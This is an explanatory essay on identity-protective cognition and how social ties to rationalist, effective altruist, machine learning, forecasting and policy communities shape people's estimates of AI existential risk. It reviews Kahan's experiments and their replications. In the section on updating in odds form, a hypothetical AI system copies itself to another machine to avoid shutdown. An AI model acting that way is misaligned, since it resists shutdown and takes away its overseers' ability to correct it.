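# Identity-protective cognition and community membership in beliefs about AI risk

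## What is identity-protective cognition, and why ask about it in the AI risk debate?

Researchers, forecasters and officials disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple civilization. Well-informed people have debated the question for weeks and barely changed their estimates of the risk. Their estimates also tend to resemble those of the people they work and socialize with.

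One possible explanation is identity-protective cognition, which means weighing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group whose members share a belief. The idea comes from research on public disputes over climate change, guns and nuclear power. Much of that research is by Dan Kahan, a Yale professor of law and psychology who leads the cultural cognition program, which studies how group values shape perceptions of risk and fact. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) describes it as a way people deflect threats to their identities and roles. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) describes it more generally, saying that people "selectively credit and dismiss evidence" so that they end up with the beliefs that prevail in their group.

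People can do this without lying or even being aware of it. To them, it feels like ordinary judgment about which studies are shoddy and which are solid. Saying one thing in public while believing another in private is a different behavior, called preference falsification. The group also doesn't have to be political. In a 2017 interview, InformalScience's *Identity*, Kahan counted any affinity group as an identity if its members share a distinctive set of values that shapes how they assess information about science. A research field or an online forum could qualify.

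The obvious rival explanation is that people simply read the evidence differently. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a short 80,000 Hours piece based on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, leans toward this explanation and points to deep-rooted differences over how abruptly the world changes and how well it withstands shocks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had a worried group and a skeptical group argue for eight weeks. Their paper, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, asks but does not settle how much of belief comes from explicit argument, how much from worldviews that people struggle to articulate, and how much from factors unrelated to evidence.

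### Updating in odds form

The number in dispute is usually a person's probability of existential catastrophe from AI by some date, often 2100, known informally as their "p(doom)". Nobody can calculate it from past frequencies, so it expresses only how confident a person is. Definitions of existential catastrophe also vary. Rosenberg and colleagues counted human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100, in which either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below 1 million, for at least a million years. Someone who also counts a future in which humans live comfortably under the permanent control of machines will report a higher number than someone who uses this definition, even if the two agree about every fact.

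The probability a person holds before seeing a given piece of evidence is the prior. Changing that probability in response to evidence or argument is updating, and how far to change it depends on the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the chance that something happens against the chance that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem then takes a short form:

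posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% learns that an AI system under test copied itself to another machine to avoid shutdown. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if the world is headed for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If she had thought the event equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have stayed at 20%. She should also stay at her current estimate if she heard the news last month and already counted it. Similarly, people who have been reading the same arguments for ten years may have already counted them.

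The odds form gives a different picture of who has moved and who has not. Here is what a likelihood ratio of 2 does to three different priors:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

A skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% and a worried person who goes from 25% to 40% have given the same evidence about the same weight, because each has roughly doubled the odds. But the skeptic may look as if he has hardly listened, and the worried person may look badly shaken, because the second change is much larger in percentage points.

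In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) illustrates this with invented people who read a study on climate change and all assign it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne goes from 33% to 60% and changes sides. Rita goes from 1% to 3% and remains a disbeliever. Someone who counted only changed minds would wrongly conclude that Rita was biased. The starting points in the AI case are even further apart. In odds, 25% is 333 times as high as 0.1%, so a skeptic at 0.1% would need more than eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 2, to reach the worried person's starting point.

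### Confirmation bias, self-interest and trust

Bayes' theorem specifies how to use a likelihood ratio but not where the ratio comes from, which is where Kahan locates the problem. Someone who wants accurate beliefs judges evidence by standards that do not depend on the conclusion. Someone with confirmation bias weighs evidence by their prior beliefs. If a report contradicts those beliefs, they conclude that its authors must be incompetent. In identity-protective cognition, a person weighs evidence by how crediting it would affect the fit between their beliefs and those of their group.

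Confirmation bias and identity-protective cognition look alike to an observer. Under identity protection, loyalty to the group shaped the person's prior and now shapes the weight they give new evidence, so prior and weight line up as they would under confirmation bias. The two predict different behavior on a brand-new topic, where people have no prior to protect but can already sense which answer suits their group. Their predictions also differ when the same evidence takes on a different social meaning. Suppose a machine learning researcher first sees an alarming test result in a petition to halt AI development, and a colleague with similar views first sees it in a proposal to fund more machine learning research. Confirmation bias should lead both to discount the result about equally, while identity protection should lead the colleague to find it more convincing than the first researcher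 does.

The difference affects which remedies might work. Kahan, in *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, notes that people whose prior beliefs only partly bias how they read the evidence will still reach the truth, but more slowly. More evidence is a reasonable remedy for them. He expects that people protecting an identity will not converge on the truth, however much valid evidence they see, unless something changes what they stand to lose by believing it.

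Identity-protective cognition also differs from self-interested reasoning. Both are forms of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a goal other than accuracy. Kahan lists several such goals, including excusing self-serving behavior, keeping a good opinion of oneself and protecting one's identity. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to judge the risk low even if all her friends judge it high. A retired professor with no shares may have no motive except to agree with friends. In practice the two motives are hard to separate in this field, because people often depend on their friends for grants and jobs.

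People also adopt beliefs because they trust their colleagues, which is mostly sensible. Social psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people move toward a group's view because they take its members' opinions as evidence, from normative influence, where they do so to be accepted. According to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally changes people's private opinions. A biologist who defers to a friend with ten years in AI research is treating the friend's opinion as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Even without social pressure, she can go wrong by counting ten friends' opinions separately when they all come from one essay and are together little stronger evidence than a single opinion.

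Identity protection can also work through trust, when a person decides who counts as an expert by checking who agrees with the group. Rosenberg and colleagues considered both kinds of influence as reasons a forecaster might follow respected peers on AI risk. They thought informational influence was more likely and left separating the two to later research.

### The communities

The rationalist community formed around essays on clear thinking that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wrote in the late 2000s, and around LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Members like to assign probabilities to their beliefs and admire people who change their minds. They meet on the forum and at local gatherings in many cities. The largest concentration is in Berkeley, California, where some share houses and offices. AI risk was a founding concern, and Yudkowsky's research organization, now called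 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is older than the forum.

Effective altruism began in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers and students who asked how to do the most good with a given donation or career. Its members meet at EA Global conferences, in university groups and on their own forum. Many work on global poverty or animal welfare and have little to do with AI. But the movement's donors, especially the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Many people are both effective altruists and rationalists.

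Machine learning researchers, who build the systems under debate, are by far the largest of these communities. They train in computer science departments, meet at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and increasingly work for companies. They have no shared position on catastrophic risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced. Researchers who specialize in AI safety often publish at the same conferences and also post on LessWrong.

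The forecasting community grew out of tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran in the early 2010s, funded by a US intelligence agency. The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. They are generalists, and their record is mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. Forecasters gather on platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, which score predictions once the outcomes are known. This community also overlaps with the others. Many rationalists forecast as a hobby, and Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week exchange that Rosenberg and colleagues organized.

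Policy people are the most scattered group. They include civil servants, legislative staff, think-tank analysts and staff at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They meet at hearings, briefings and summits in Washington, London and Brussels. Most came to AI from law, security or economics. Some arrived through fellowships funded by effective altruist donors, and their colleagues do not always welcome that connection.

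Two other camps define themselves partly against the people worried about extinction. AI ethics researchers study harms that existing systems cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction that flatters AI companies. Their main conference is FAccT, which stands for fairness, accountability and transparency. Accelerationists, who are most visible on X and among technology investors, believe that faster AI progress is good for humanity and that restrictions are the greater danger. Some call themselves "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a mocking reference to effective altruism.

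These labels are loose. A match between a person's community and their opinion is also weak evidence of social pressure, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join LessWrong.

### Social cost, and who stands accused

The social cost of updating is what a person loses in trust, status, friendship, funding or work by changing a view the group cares about. The loss need not be dramatic. Old allies may stop sending drafts for comment, or a grant may go to someone whose views seem more reliable. The loss varies a good deal between people, since communities reward different views and some reward changing one's mind. It is greatest for people whose friends, employer and landlord all belong to the same community.

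Each side accuses the other of letting the social consequences of changing their minds shape their beliefs. Critics of those worried about AI say that rationalists are a small, tight-knit group with a high opinion of their own reasoning, that belief in high AI risk has become part of what marks a member, and that such groups do not usually weigh evidence on their central beliefs with much detachment. Defenders answer that a culture that honors changing one's mind should do better than most. This is a fair point, but such a culture can still discourage members from deciding that AI risk is low.

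Critics of people who are unworried about AI risk argue that those who have built their careers on AI have a strong motive not to see it as a threat. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio makes this argument partly about himself. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of advanced AI and understood the argument, but kept "looking the other way". Accepting the conclusion would have meant questioning the value of his own work, and he thinks human nature pushes researchers toward reassuring arguments.

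Bengio's account is only one person's, written after he had changed sides. Much of it concerns self-image more than standing among colleagues, and Kahan treats the two as separate motives. Bengio also changed his mind in response to evidence. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and accepted the warnings he had set aside. He asks people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine what lies behind their certainty.

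Neither accusation, even if true, would settle how dangerous AI is, since people can hold a correct belief for social reasons. Both are also hard to check. According to a summary of Kahan (2015) on whether scientists share the public's bias, scientists can use skills from their training to defend their group's standing just as effectively as to find the truth, and a researcher defending that standing can appear to be legitimately skeptical.

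## How could a belief about AI protect a person's place in a group?

Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, argues that an ordinary woman's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate or on climate policy, whether she acts on it as a voter, a shopper or a participant in public debate. If she is wrong, neither she nor anyone she cares about is in more danger as a result. But her friends and colleagues may treat her opinion as a sign of whose side she is on. Kahan writes that a belief out of keeping with her group's could mark her as "untrustworthy or stupid" and damage relationships she depends on. She therefore does better if her reasoning leads her to the group's view.

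When everyone reasons toward the view of their own group, a society is less likely to agree on evidence it needs to protect itself. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, calls this the "tragedy of the science communication commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin by each grazing a few more animals. Knowing about the tragedy doesn't help much, because no single person can prevent it by reasoning differently.

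The argument applies only to facts that have become signs of group membership, and most never do. As Kahan points out, people with very different values agree about the benefits of medical X-rays, and a person's view of X-rays doesn't put their friendships at risk.

### A payoff comparison with invented numbers

The figures here are invented and only illustrate how the comparison works. Let q be the chance that one person's view changes a collective decision about AI for the better, V what the better decision is worth to her in dollars, and S the social cost of updating, also in dollars. Following the evidence away from her group pays if

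q × V > S

A schoolteacher whose friends all laugh at the idea of dangerous AI might come across good evidence that the danger is real. An AI researcher at a safety organization might come across good evidence that the danger is smaller than her colleagues think. If the researcher advises legislators and sits on a hiring panel, her view can affect a law or who gets to work on a problem.

| | Schoolteacher | AI researcher |
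|---|---|---|
| Chance that her view changes the decision (q) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worth of the better decision to her (V) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected gain from following the evidence (q × V) | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Social cost of updating (S) | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Net result of leaving the group's view | a loss of about $2,000 | a loss of $40,000 |

Both women do better by staying with their group. The researcher's view is 100,000 times as likely to matter, but her salary, her references and most of her friends come from the people she would be disagreeing with. Disagreeing would become the better choice for her if her chance of affecting the decision rose above 1 in 200, or if her employer valued dissent enough to bring the social cost below $10,000. People with more influence over policy therefore have a stronger reason to be accurate, but they may also lose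 more by disagreeing.

Now suppose the better decision is worth $10 million to each of 100 million people. The teacher's change of mind is then worth an expected 10 cents to each of them, or $10 million in total. She gets only 10 cents of that benefit but bears the whole $2,000 cost. Her friends' disapproval would disappear if they all changed their minds together, but none of them gains by changing first.

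The result depends heavily on V. Kahan counts only harm to the person and to people she cares about. Someone who cares about all of humanity, as many effective altruists try to, might put V at $1 trillion. A chance of 1 in 100 million is then worth $10,000, and even the teacher should follow the evidence. In theory, this is a serious problem for applying Kahan's argument to people who chose their work because of the stakes. It is less clear that they think this way in practice, because a friend's coldness hurts immediately, while a tiny chance of helping billions of strangers is hard to feel.

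People don't have to weigh these consequences consciously. In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2021) argues that people sometimes form beliefs based on unconscious expectations about how others will react, and that others often reward ungrounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He counts identity-protective cognition as one example of this, alongside rationalization and flattering illusions about oneself.

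Kahan says that people who reason this way show too much rationality, not too little. In *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why being rational only when it helps your cause wouldn't still count as too little. They disagree largely about what "rational" means. *The expressive rationality of inaccurate perceptions* (Kahan, 2017) rejects the assumption that being rational means forming accurate beliefs, while Caplan keeps it. Most participants in the debate about AI risk are intelligent and know they are, but under either definition intelligence doesn't guarantee protection against this kind of reasoning.

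### Five routes from group to belief

A person's belief can come to match their group's in at least five ways. Kahan's argument covers some of them better than others.

Kahan's own work centers on discounting, or giving unwelcome evidence too little weight. The woman in the earlier example should have gone from 20% to 43% on hearing that an AI system had copied itself to avoid shutdown. If she found enough fault with the report to treat the likelihood ratio as 1.2 instead of 3, she would go to 23% and feel that she had been fair. Kahan expects good reasoners to be especially capable of this. Even people who put little effort into thinking can fit in by following their peers and leaders. People who enjoy hard thinking can also rebut counterarguments and work out which position suits their group on obscure technical points, which are common in the AI debate.

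The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have a related theory that doesn't require a group. In *Mindful Economics* (2016), they treat beliefs as assets that people invest in and protect, because a belief can be pleasant to hold or can keep a person motivated. Bénabou's earlier paper *Groupthink* (2013) explains how denial can spread through an organization without anyone punishing dissent. For example, an engineer might suspect that her company's next AI system is dangerous. Facing the facts is useful to her if her colleagues would stop on hearing bad news. But if they will build the system regardless and she can't easily leave, facing the facts only brings her dread, so she has a reason to join them in denial.

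Other people avoid the evidence instead of discounting it. A machine learning researcher may leave a book about AI catastrophe unread, and a worried rationalist may skip an economist's case that AI will spread slowly. Most avoidance happens because people lack time, but in motivated ignorance, the person would rather not know even if learning took no time or effort. In a summary of his article *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, Williams argues that publishing more facts won't solve this, because the person is avoiding the facts. He recommends changing the incentives that discourage people from knowing.

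A person can also take in the evidence, change her mind and keep quiet. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification and described it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person choosing what to say in public weighs the effect on her reputation, the discomfort of not speaking her mind, and the effect on the outcome, which is usually negligible. Kuran calls the satisfaction of speaking one's mind "expressive utility". Kahan uses the same phrase for nearly the opposite, the benefit of holding beliefs that express loyalty to a group. Kuran also thinks public silence eventually changes private opinion, because newcomers hear only the arguments people are willing to make aloud. A graduate student who never hears a professor admit to worrying about AI risk may conclude that no serious person worries about it.

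Trust in the group's own experts is the hardest route to judge, because much of that trust is sensible. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished normative from informational influence in 1955, after an experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines while hearing other people's wrong answers. Participants who answered anonymously went along with the wrong answers less often than those who answered face to face, but they still made more mistakes than people judging alone, presumably because some of them took the others' answers as evidence.

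People misplace their trust when they judge expertise by agreement with their group. Suppose a man hears from 20 specialists who are evenly split. He dismisses eight of the ten who disagree with his group, saying they lack the right background, and now sees a 10 to 2 majority for his side. On AI risk, he can easily find reasonable grounds for dismissing experts, each of which favors a different community. He can say that only people who build the systems understand them, that only people who have studied catastrophic risk have thought about the question, or that only people with good forecasting records should make forecasts.

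Finally, the group may have had no influence on the belief. A student might read an essay about AI risk, find it convincing and then start going to rationalist meetups, in which case she held the belief before she had any standing to protect. Members who stop worrying may also leave, and surveys of the community will then keep showing the same level of worry even though many people have changed their minds. Kahan's argument isn't needed to explain why people like this student joined, but it may still help explain why they stay convinced once their friends and jobs depend on the community.

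These routes differ in what an observer should expect to find:

| Route | Private belief | Public statements | Movement after argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Near the group's view, and sincere | Same as the private belief | Little, even after strong evidence, unless accepting it stops threatening the person's standing |
| Avoidance | Near the group's view, with gaps in knowledge of the other side's case | Same as the private belief, and vague about the other side's case | Possibly a lot, if the person has to sit through the argument |
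| Preference falsification | Possibly far from the group's view | Near the group's view | Normal in private, invisible in public until speaking feels safe |
| Trust in the group's experts | Near the group's view, often at second hand | Same as the private belief, with appeals to the group's experts | Little after outsiders' arguments, a lot if a trusted insider changes sides |
| Joining because of agreement | Near the group's view since before joining | Same as the private belief | As much as the person thinks the evidence warrants, and those who move far may leave |

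Anonymous questions are a good way to detect preference falsification, because it is the only form of social influence discussed here in which people knowingly misstate their views. Anonymity would not remove every social influence, though. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2020) note that people sometimes conform to gain others' regard and sometimes because they feel obliged to. A person who feels she owes her colleagues loyalty may still feel that obligation when nobody can see her answer.

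Kuran's theory also explains how a silent group could change suddenly. Imagine ten researchers at a company who all privately think its plans are reckless. The first will speak up even if nobody else has. The second and third will each speak once two people have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first speaks, and he looks like a crank. If the second becomes a little braver and needs only one person to go before her, she speaks, then the third does, and soon all ten have. To an outsider, opinion would seem to have changed dramatically, although nobody's private estimate of the risk has changed.

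### Does the argument explain belief or only speech?

Comparing the payoffs doesn't explain why the teacher's belief itself would change, which Kahan's argument requires. Her friends can't see what she believes, so they react to what she says and does. She could keep an accurate belief to herself and repeat the group's view at dinner, with only whatever discomfort comes from pretending.

A sincere belief may protect a person's place in a group because sincere people are more convincing. Kahan says that a belief reliably disposes a person to act in ways that show her commitments to those who judge her character, while someone who is pretending has to remember to act that way every time. In *A tribal mind* (2020), the philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues that the function of some beliefs is to be noticed by others and to influence how they behave, mostly for the benefits of showing loyalty to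 the tribe. On his page for *The Signaling Mind*, a book in progress, he describes these states as "both genuine beliefs and literal signals".

Neil Levy, another philosopher, thinks Funkhouser's case is persuasive but too narrow. Levy's reply, *Showing our seams*, adds beliefs that serve as signals to oneself and mental states that fall short of full belief. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, he argues that some people who report strange beliefs, such as that the Earth is flat, are insincere. All of these could exist in the AI debate. Of three people who give a p(doom) of 30%, one may have thought about it for years, another may half-believe a number that sounds right among friends, and the third may be joking.

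Economists and political scientists have tried to separate what people believe from what they say by paying them for correct answers. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, and they suggested that much of the gap had been partisan cheering. Kahan replies that quiz questions don't test how people weigh new evidence. He also thinks the paid answers are the misleading ones, since nobody pays citizens to be right about global warming in ordinary life, and the beliefs they form without payment guide their behavior. His reply is fair as a description of voters, but it leaves open whether their unpaid answers are sincere, because a person who gives a different answer for money may have known that answer all along.

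People's sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe than their words. In Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale*, Funkhouser gives the example of Covid skepticism, which can win approval where most people share it but does harm when it leads someone to refuse a vaccine. People who refuse vaccines presumably mean what they say. Sacrifices based on beliefs about AI are harder to interpret. Someone who expects catastrophe within ten years might stop saving for retirement or decide against having children, and either choice would suggest real belief. Leaving a good job to work on AI safety is also a sacrifice, but the person's new friends and employer will reward it, so it could reflect a wish to belong as well as a belief.

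### Does it fit people who earn a living by being right?

Kahan's first step is about people whose mistakes have no consequences, but scientists, forecasters and policy analysts are supposed to be different because accuracy is their job. The best evidence that a profession can protect people from identity-protective cognition comes from law. In *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, Kahan, Hoffman, Evans and colleagues (2016) gave judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public ambiguous statutes to interpret, with details chosen to provoke their political loyalties. The students were nearly as biased as the public, while the judges and the 217 lawyers reached similar answers whatever their values. But on climate change and legalizing marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided along the same lines as everyone else, so their training seems to have protected them only within their own field.

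Kahan cites a 1993 experiment in which Jonathan Koehler gave an invented study of extrasensory perception to scientists who had spent years defending or debunking parapsychology. Each side rated the study's methods as better when the result supported its position. Researchers usually call this confirmation bias, because Koehler varied only whether the result matched what the scientists already believed. Kahan thinks identity may also have been involved, since the scientists had built careers on the answer. He also warns that members of a profession can agree on something false if accepting it has become a mark of basic competence. Agreement among machine learning researchers, or among AI safety researchers, is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

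AI researchers resemble the judges on some questions and the parapsychologists on others. A researcher who predicts that a new training method will work finds out within days or weeks whether she was right, and colleagues notice if she is often wrong. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting whether AI will destroy civilization. Technical knowledge bears on the question, but so do politics, economics and war, in which computer scientists have no special training.

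Feedback is also very weak on any question that resolves in 2100, whereas approval from colleagues comes the same day someone gives an estimate. A 30-year-old who gives an estimate in 2026 would be 104 when the question resolves. At 3% interest, a $10,000 prize payable in 2100 is worth only about $1,100 today, and people who predicted a catastrophe could not collect the prize if it happened.

The years before 2100 don't settle much either. Suppose a woman puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and thinks that if one is coming, there is a 90% chance it won't happen by 2030. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, her likelihood ratio is 0.9 and her estimate falls to 23%. She has updated correctly, though a skeptic may think she is refusing to admit a mistake. Forecasts about AI capabilities or accidents over the next year or two do resolve, and can embarrass people. But they constrain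 views about 2100 only as far as both sides agree on what the results imply, and the two sides often disagree about that.

When a community honors members for changing their minds, they lose less standing by doing so and might even gain some. This should work well for questions that resolve soon, because a forecasting platform can score the answers. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so members have to judge one another by something else. They may admire careful reasoning whatever estimate it produces, in which case a member can change their mind with little loss of standing. But they may also, without noticing, judge reasoning to be more careful when it ends near their own estimate.

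## What did the cultural cognition experiments find, and have they held up?

If people weigh evidence in ways that protect their place in a group, they should find the same evidence more convincing when it supports the group's view. Kahan and his colleagues have tested this on thousands of Americans, mostly with political topics. They often sort people by two scales of values, one running from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. Communitarians believe that society should look after its members even if that limits their freedom. In disputes over environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists tend to think the danger is exaggerated, while egalitarian communitarians tend to take it seriously. Other studies sort people by party and ideology.

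Democrats and Republicans are an imperfect stand-in for machine learning researchers and rationalists. But these experiments are the main evidence that identity-protective cognition exists, so it matters whether they replicate.

### Who counts as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman described an experiment with about 1,500 US adults. Participants read about invented scientists who had taught at leading universities and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. They also read excerpts from the scientists' books on climate change, nuclear waste and concealed handguns. Each excerpt came in two versions, one calling the risk high and the other low. Participants then said whether they thought the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

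When the author warned about climate change, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played the danger down, hierarchical individualists were the more likely group to accept him. His credentials were identical in both versions, so the difference must come from his conclusion. The two groups also disagreed about what most scientists believe. That would make sense if each had spent years counting only the experts it agreed with, like the man in the earlier example who counted an even split among 20 specialists as a 10 to 2 majority.

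A year later, Kahan and another group of colleagues published *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They asked 1,540 US adults how serious a risk climate change poses, and tested their knowledge of science and their skill with numbers. The people with high scores disagreed with each other the most. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less concern among hierarchical individualists. If the public disagreed because many people don't understand the science, high scorers should have mostly agreed with each other.

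This was a survey, so it can't show that knowledge causes people's views to diverge, but the pattern seems solid. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found something similar for climate change, evolution and stem cell research in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They found little evidence of the pattern for genetically modified food, which fits Kahan's view that only some topics become signs of group membership.

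### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used an experiment to ask whether better reasoners are more biased. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 US adults, meaning their ability with numbers and their habit of thinking carefully about them. Each participant then read about one invented study and said what it showed. Some of them saw these results from a trial of a new skin cream:

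| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The right way to read the table is to compare the proportion of each group that got better. About 75% of the people who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), so people who used the cream were more likely to get worse. Many people look only along the top row, see that 223 users got better while 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works, ignoring everyone who didn't use it. Others look down the first column and see that 223 is more than 107, but they overlook that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without.

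A second set of participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. Everyone else saw the numbers presented as results on whether crime fell or rose in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The ban cut crime in one version and increased it in the other.

Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream version. About 75% of the most numerate tenth got it right, and their politics made no difference. With the gun ban, only 57% of that group did, and people were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that this advantage was 25 percentage points for people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 points for those who had answered seven. They concluded that numerate people do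 the arithmetic only when they dislike the easy, wrong reading.

The paper became famous for the difference between 25 and 45 points, but that 20-point estimate was not very precise, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16. Only about a tenth of the sample answered seven or more questions correctly, so roughly 55 of these people would have seen a gun table. Dividing them by party and table version leaves about 14 in each group. The estimate also drew on everyone else's answers, but 14 people per group are too few to support a claim about highly numerate partisans.

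### The replications

Other researchers have had trouble replicating this result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, listed ten follow-up papers by others. One, from Australia, replicated the finding, six failed to, and three had mixed results. They counted Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, though other researchers have described it as a failed replication. Preregistering a study means publicly committing to a plan in advance, which makes it harder to keep trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.

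Kahan and Peters responded to early reports of failed replications in a 2017 paper, arguing that a proper test needs a large sample that resembles the US public and that many of the replications had used small groups of people who were easy to recruit. That year, a guest writer on Kahan's website asked whether one of the first failures, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication. Their study mainly tested a method for reducing bias.

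To address this complaint, Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes to the original topic, gun control. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the pattern leaned in the opposite direction to the original finding. People with below-average numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with only 2 points for people with above-average numeracy, although the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

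The bias doesn't appear everywhere, either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them. This is surprising because Americans were arguing bitterly about most of these topics at the time.

A later test suggests that much of the difficulty comes from fractions. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 people the skin cream or gun problem. Some saw the usual table, and others saw the same figures on number lines like those used in schools to teach fractions. Accuracy was 75% higher with the number lines, whichever side the data favored. Yu and Opfer found no sign that numeracy increased bias when they compared participants by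 political identity, but they did when they compared them by their prior beliefs about gun control. Their study has weaknesses too. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the sort of sample Kahan objects to, and they registered their plan only after analyzing the first 429 participants.

The claim that numerate people are more biased has failed too often to treat as a general fact about how people think, though it might still be true for some topics or countries. The simpler claim, that people judge evidence more favorably when it suits their side, has held up better. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found a moderate bias, about equally strong in liberals and conservatives. This bias is probably smaller than Kahan's gun experiment suggested. The two teams calculated their figures differently, but the gap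 between 9 and 45 points is large.

The replications give little reason to believe Kahan's prediction that people who are especially good at arguing are also especially good at fooling themselves. In Stagnaro and colleagues' data, the better reasoners were right more often. There is therefore little reason to say this of rationalists or AI researchers, or to blame an opponent's stubbornness about AI on his cleverness.

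### Is it identity, or is it what people already believed?

Some researchers accept the results but doubt the interpretation. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about guns and the climate as well as in their loyalties, so their beliefs could explain why they treat the same study differently. Even a person who wants only to be accurate has good reason to be more suspicious of a source that contradicts what she already believes. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate change in 2019, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made it about political reasoning more generally in 2020.

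In the expert experiment, people's prior beliefs about climate change could make them disagree widely about a scientist's expertise, even if they gave no thought to their friends. Suppose two women read a professor who says that climate change is harmless. Both initially think there is a 50% chance that he is a good scientist, and both assume that good scientists get such questions right 90% of the time and bad ones only half the time. The first woman is 95% sure that climate change is dangerous. By Bayes' theorem, she should now put the chance that he is a good scientist at about 22%. The second is 95% sure that it is harmless, so she should put the chance at about 63%.

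His opinion should still carry the same weight with both women. On these assumptions, he has a 70% chance of calling climate change harmless if it is and a 30% chance if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7 to 3 for each woman. The first should raise her probability that climate change is harmless from 5% to about 11%, and the second from 95% to about 98%. If the first woman stayed at 5%, she would be making a mistake, and identity protection might explain it. But Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked people only whether the author was an expert, so their result can't show whether anyone gave his opinion too little weight.

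The two women's views will also move further apart over time. They now have different opinions of the professor, so the next thing he writes should influence the second woman more than the first. In this way, two people who have followed the AI debate for ten years could end up trusting entirely different experts, even if both were honest throughout.

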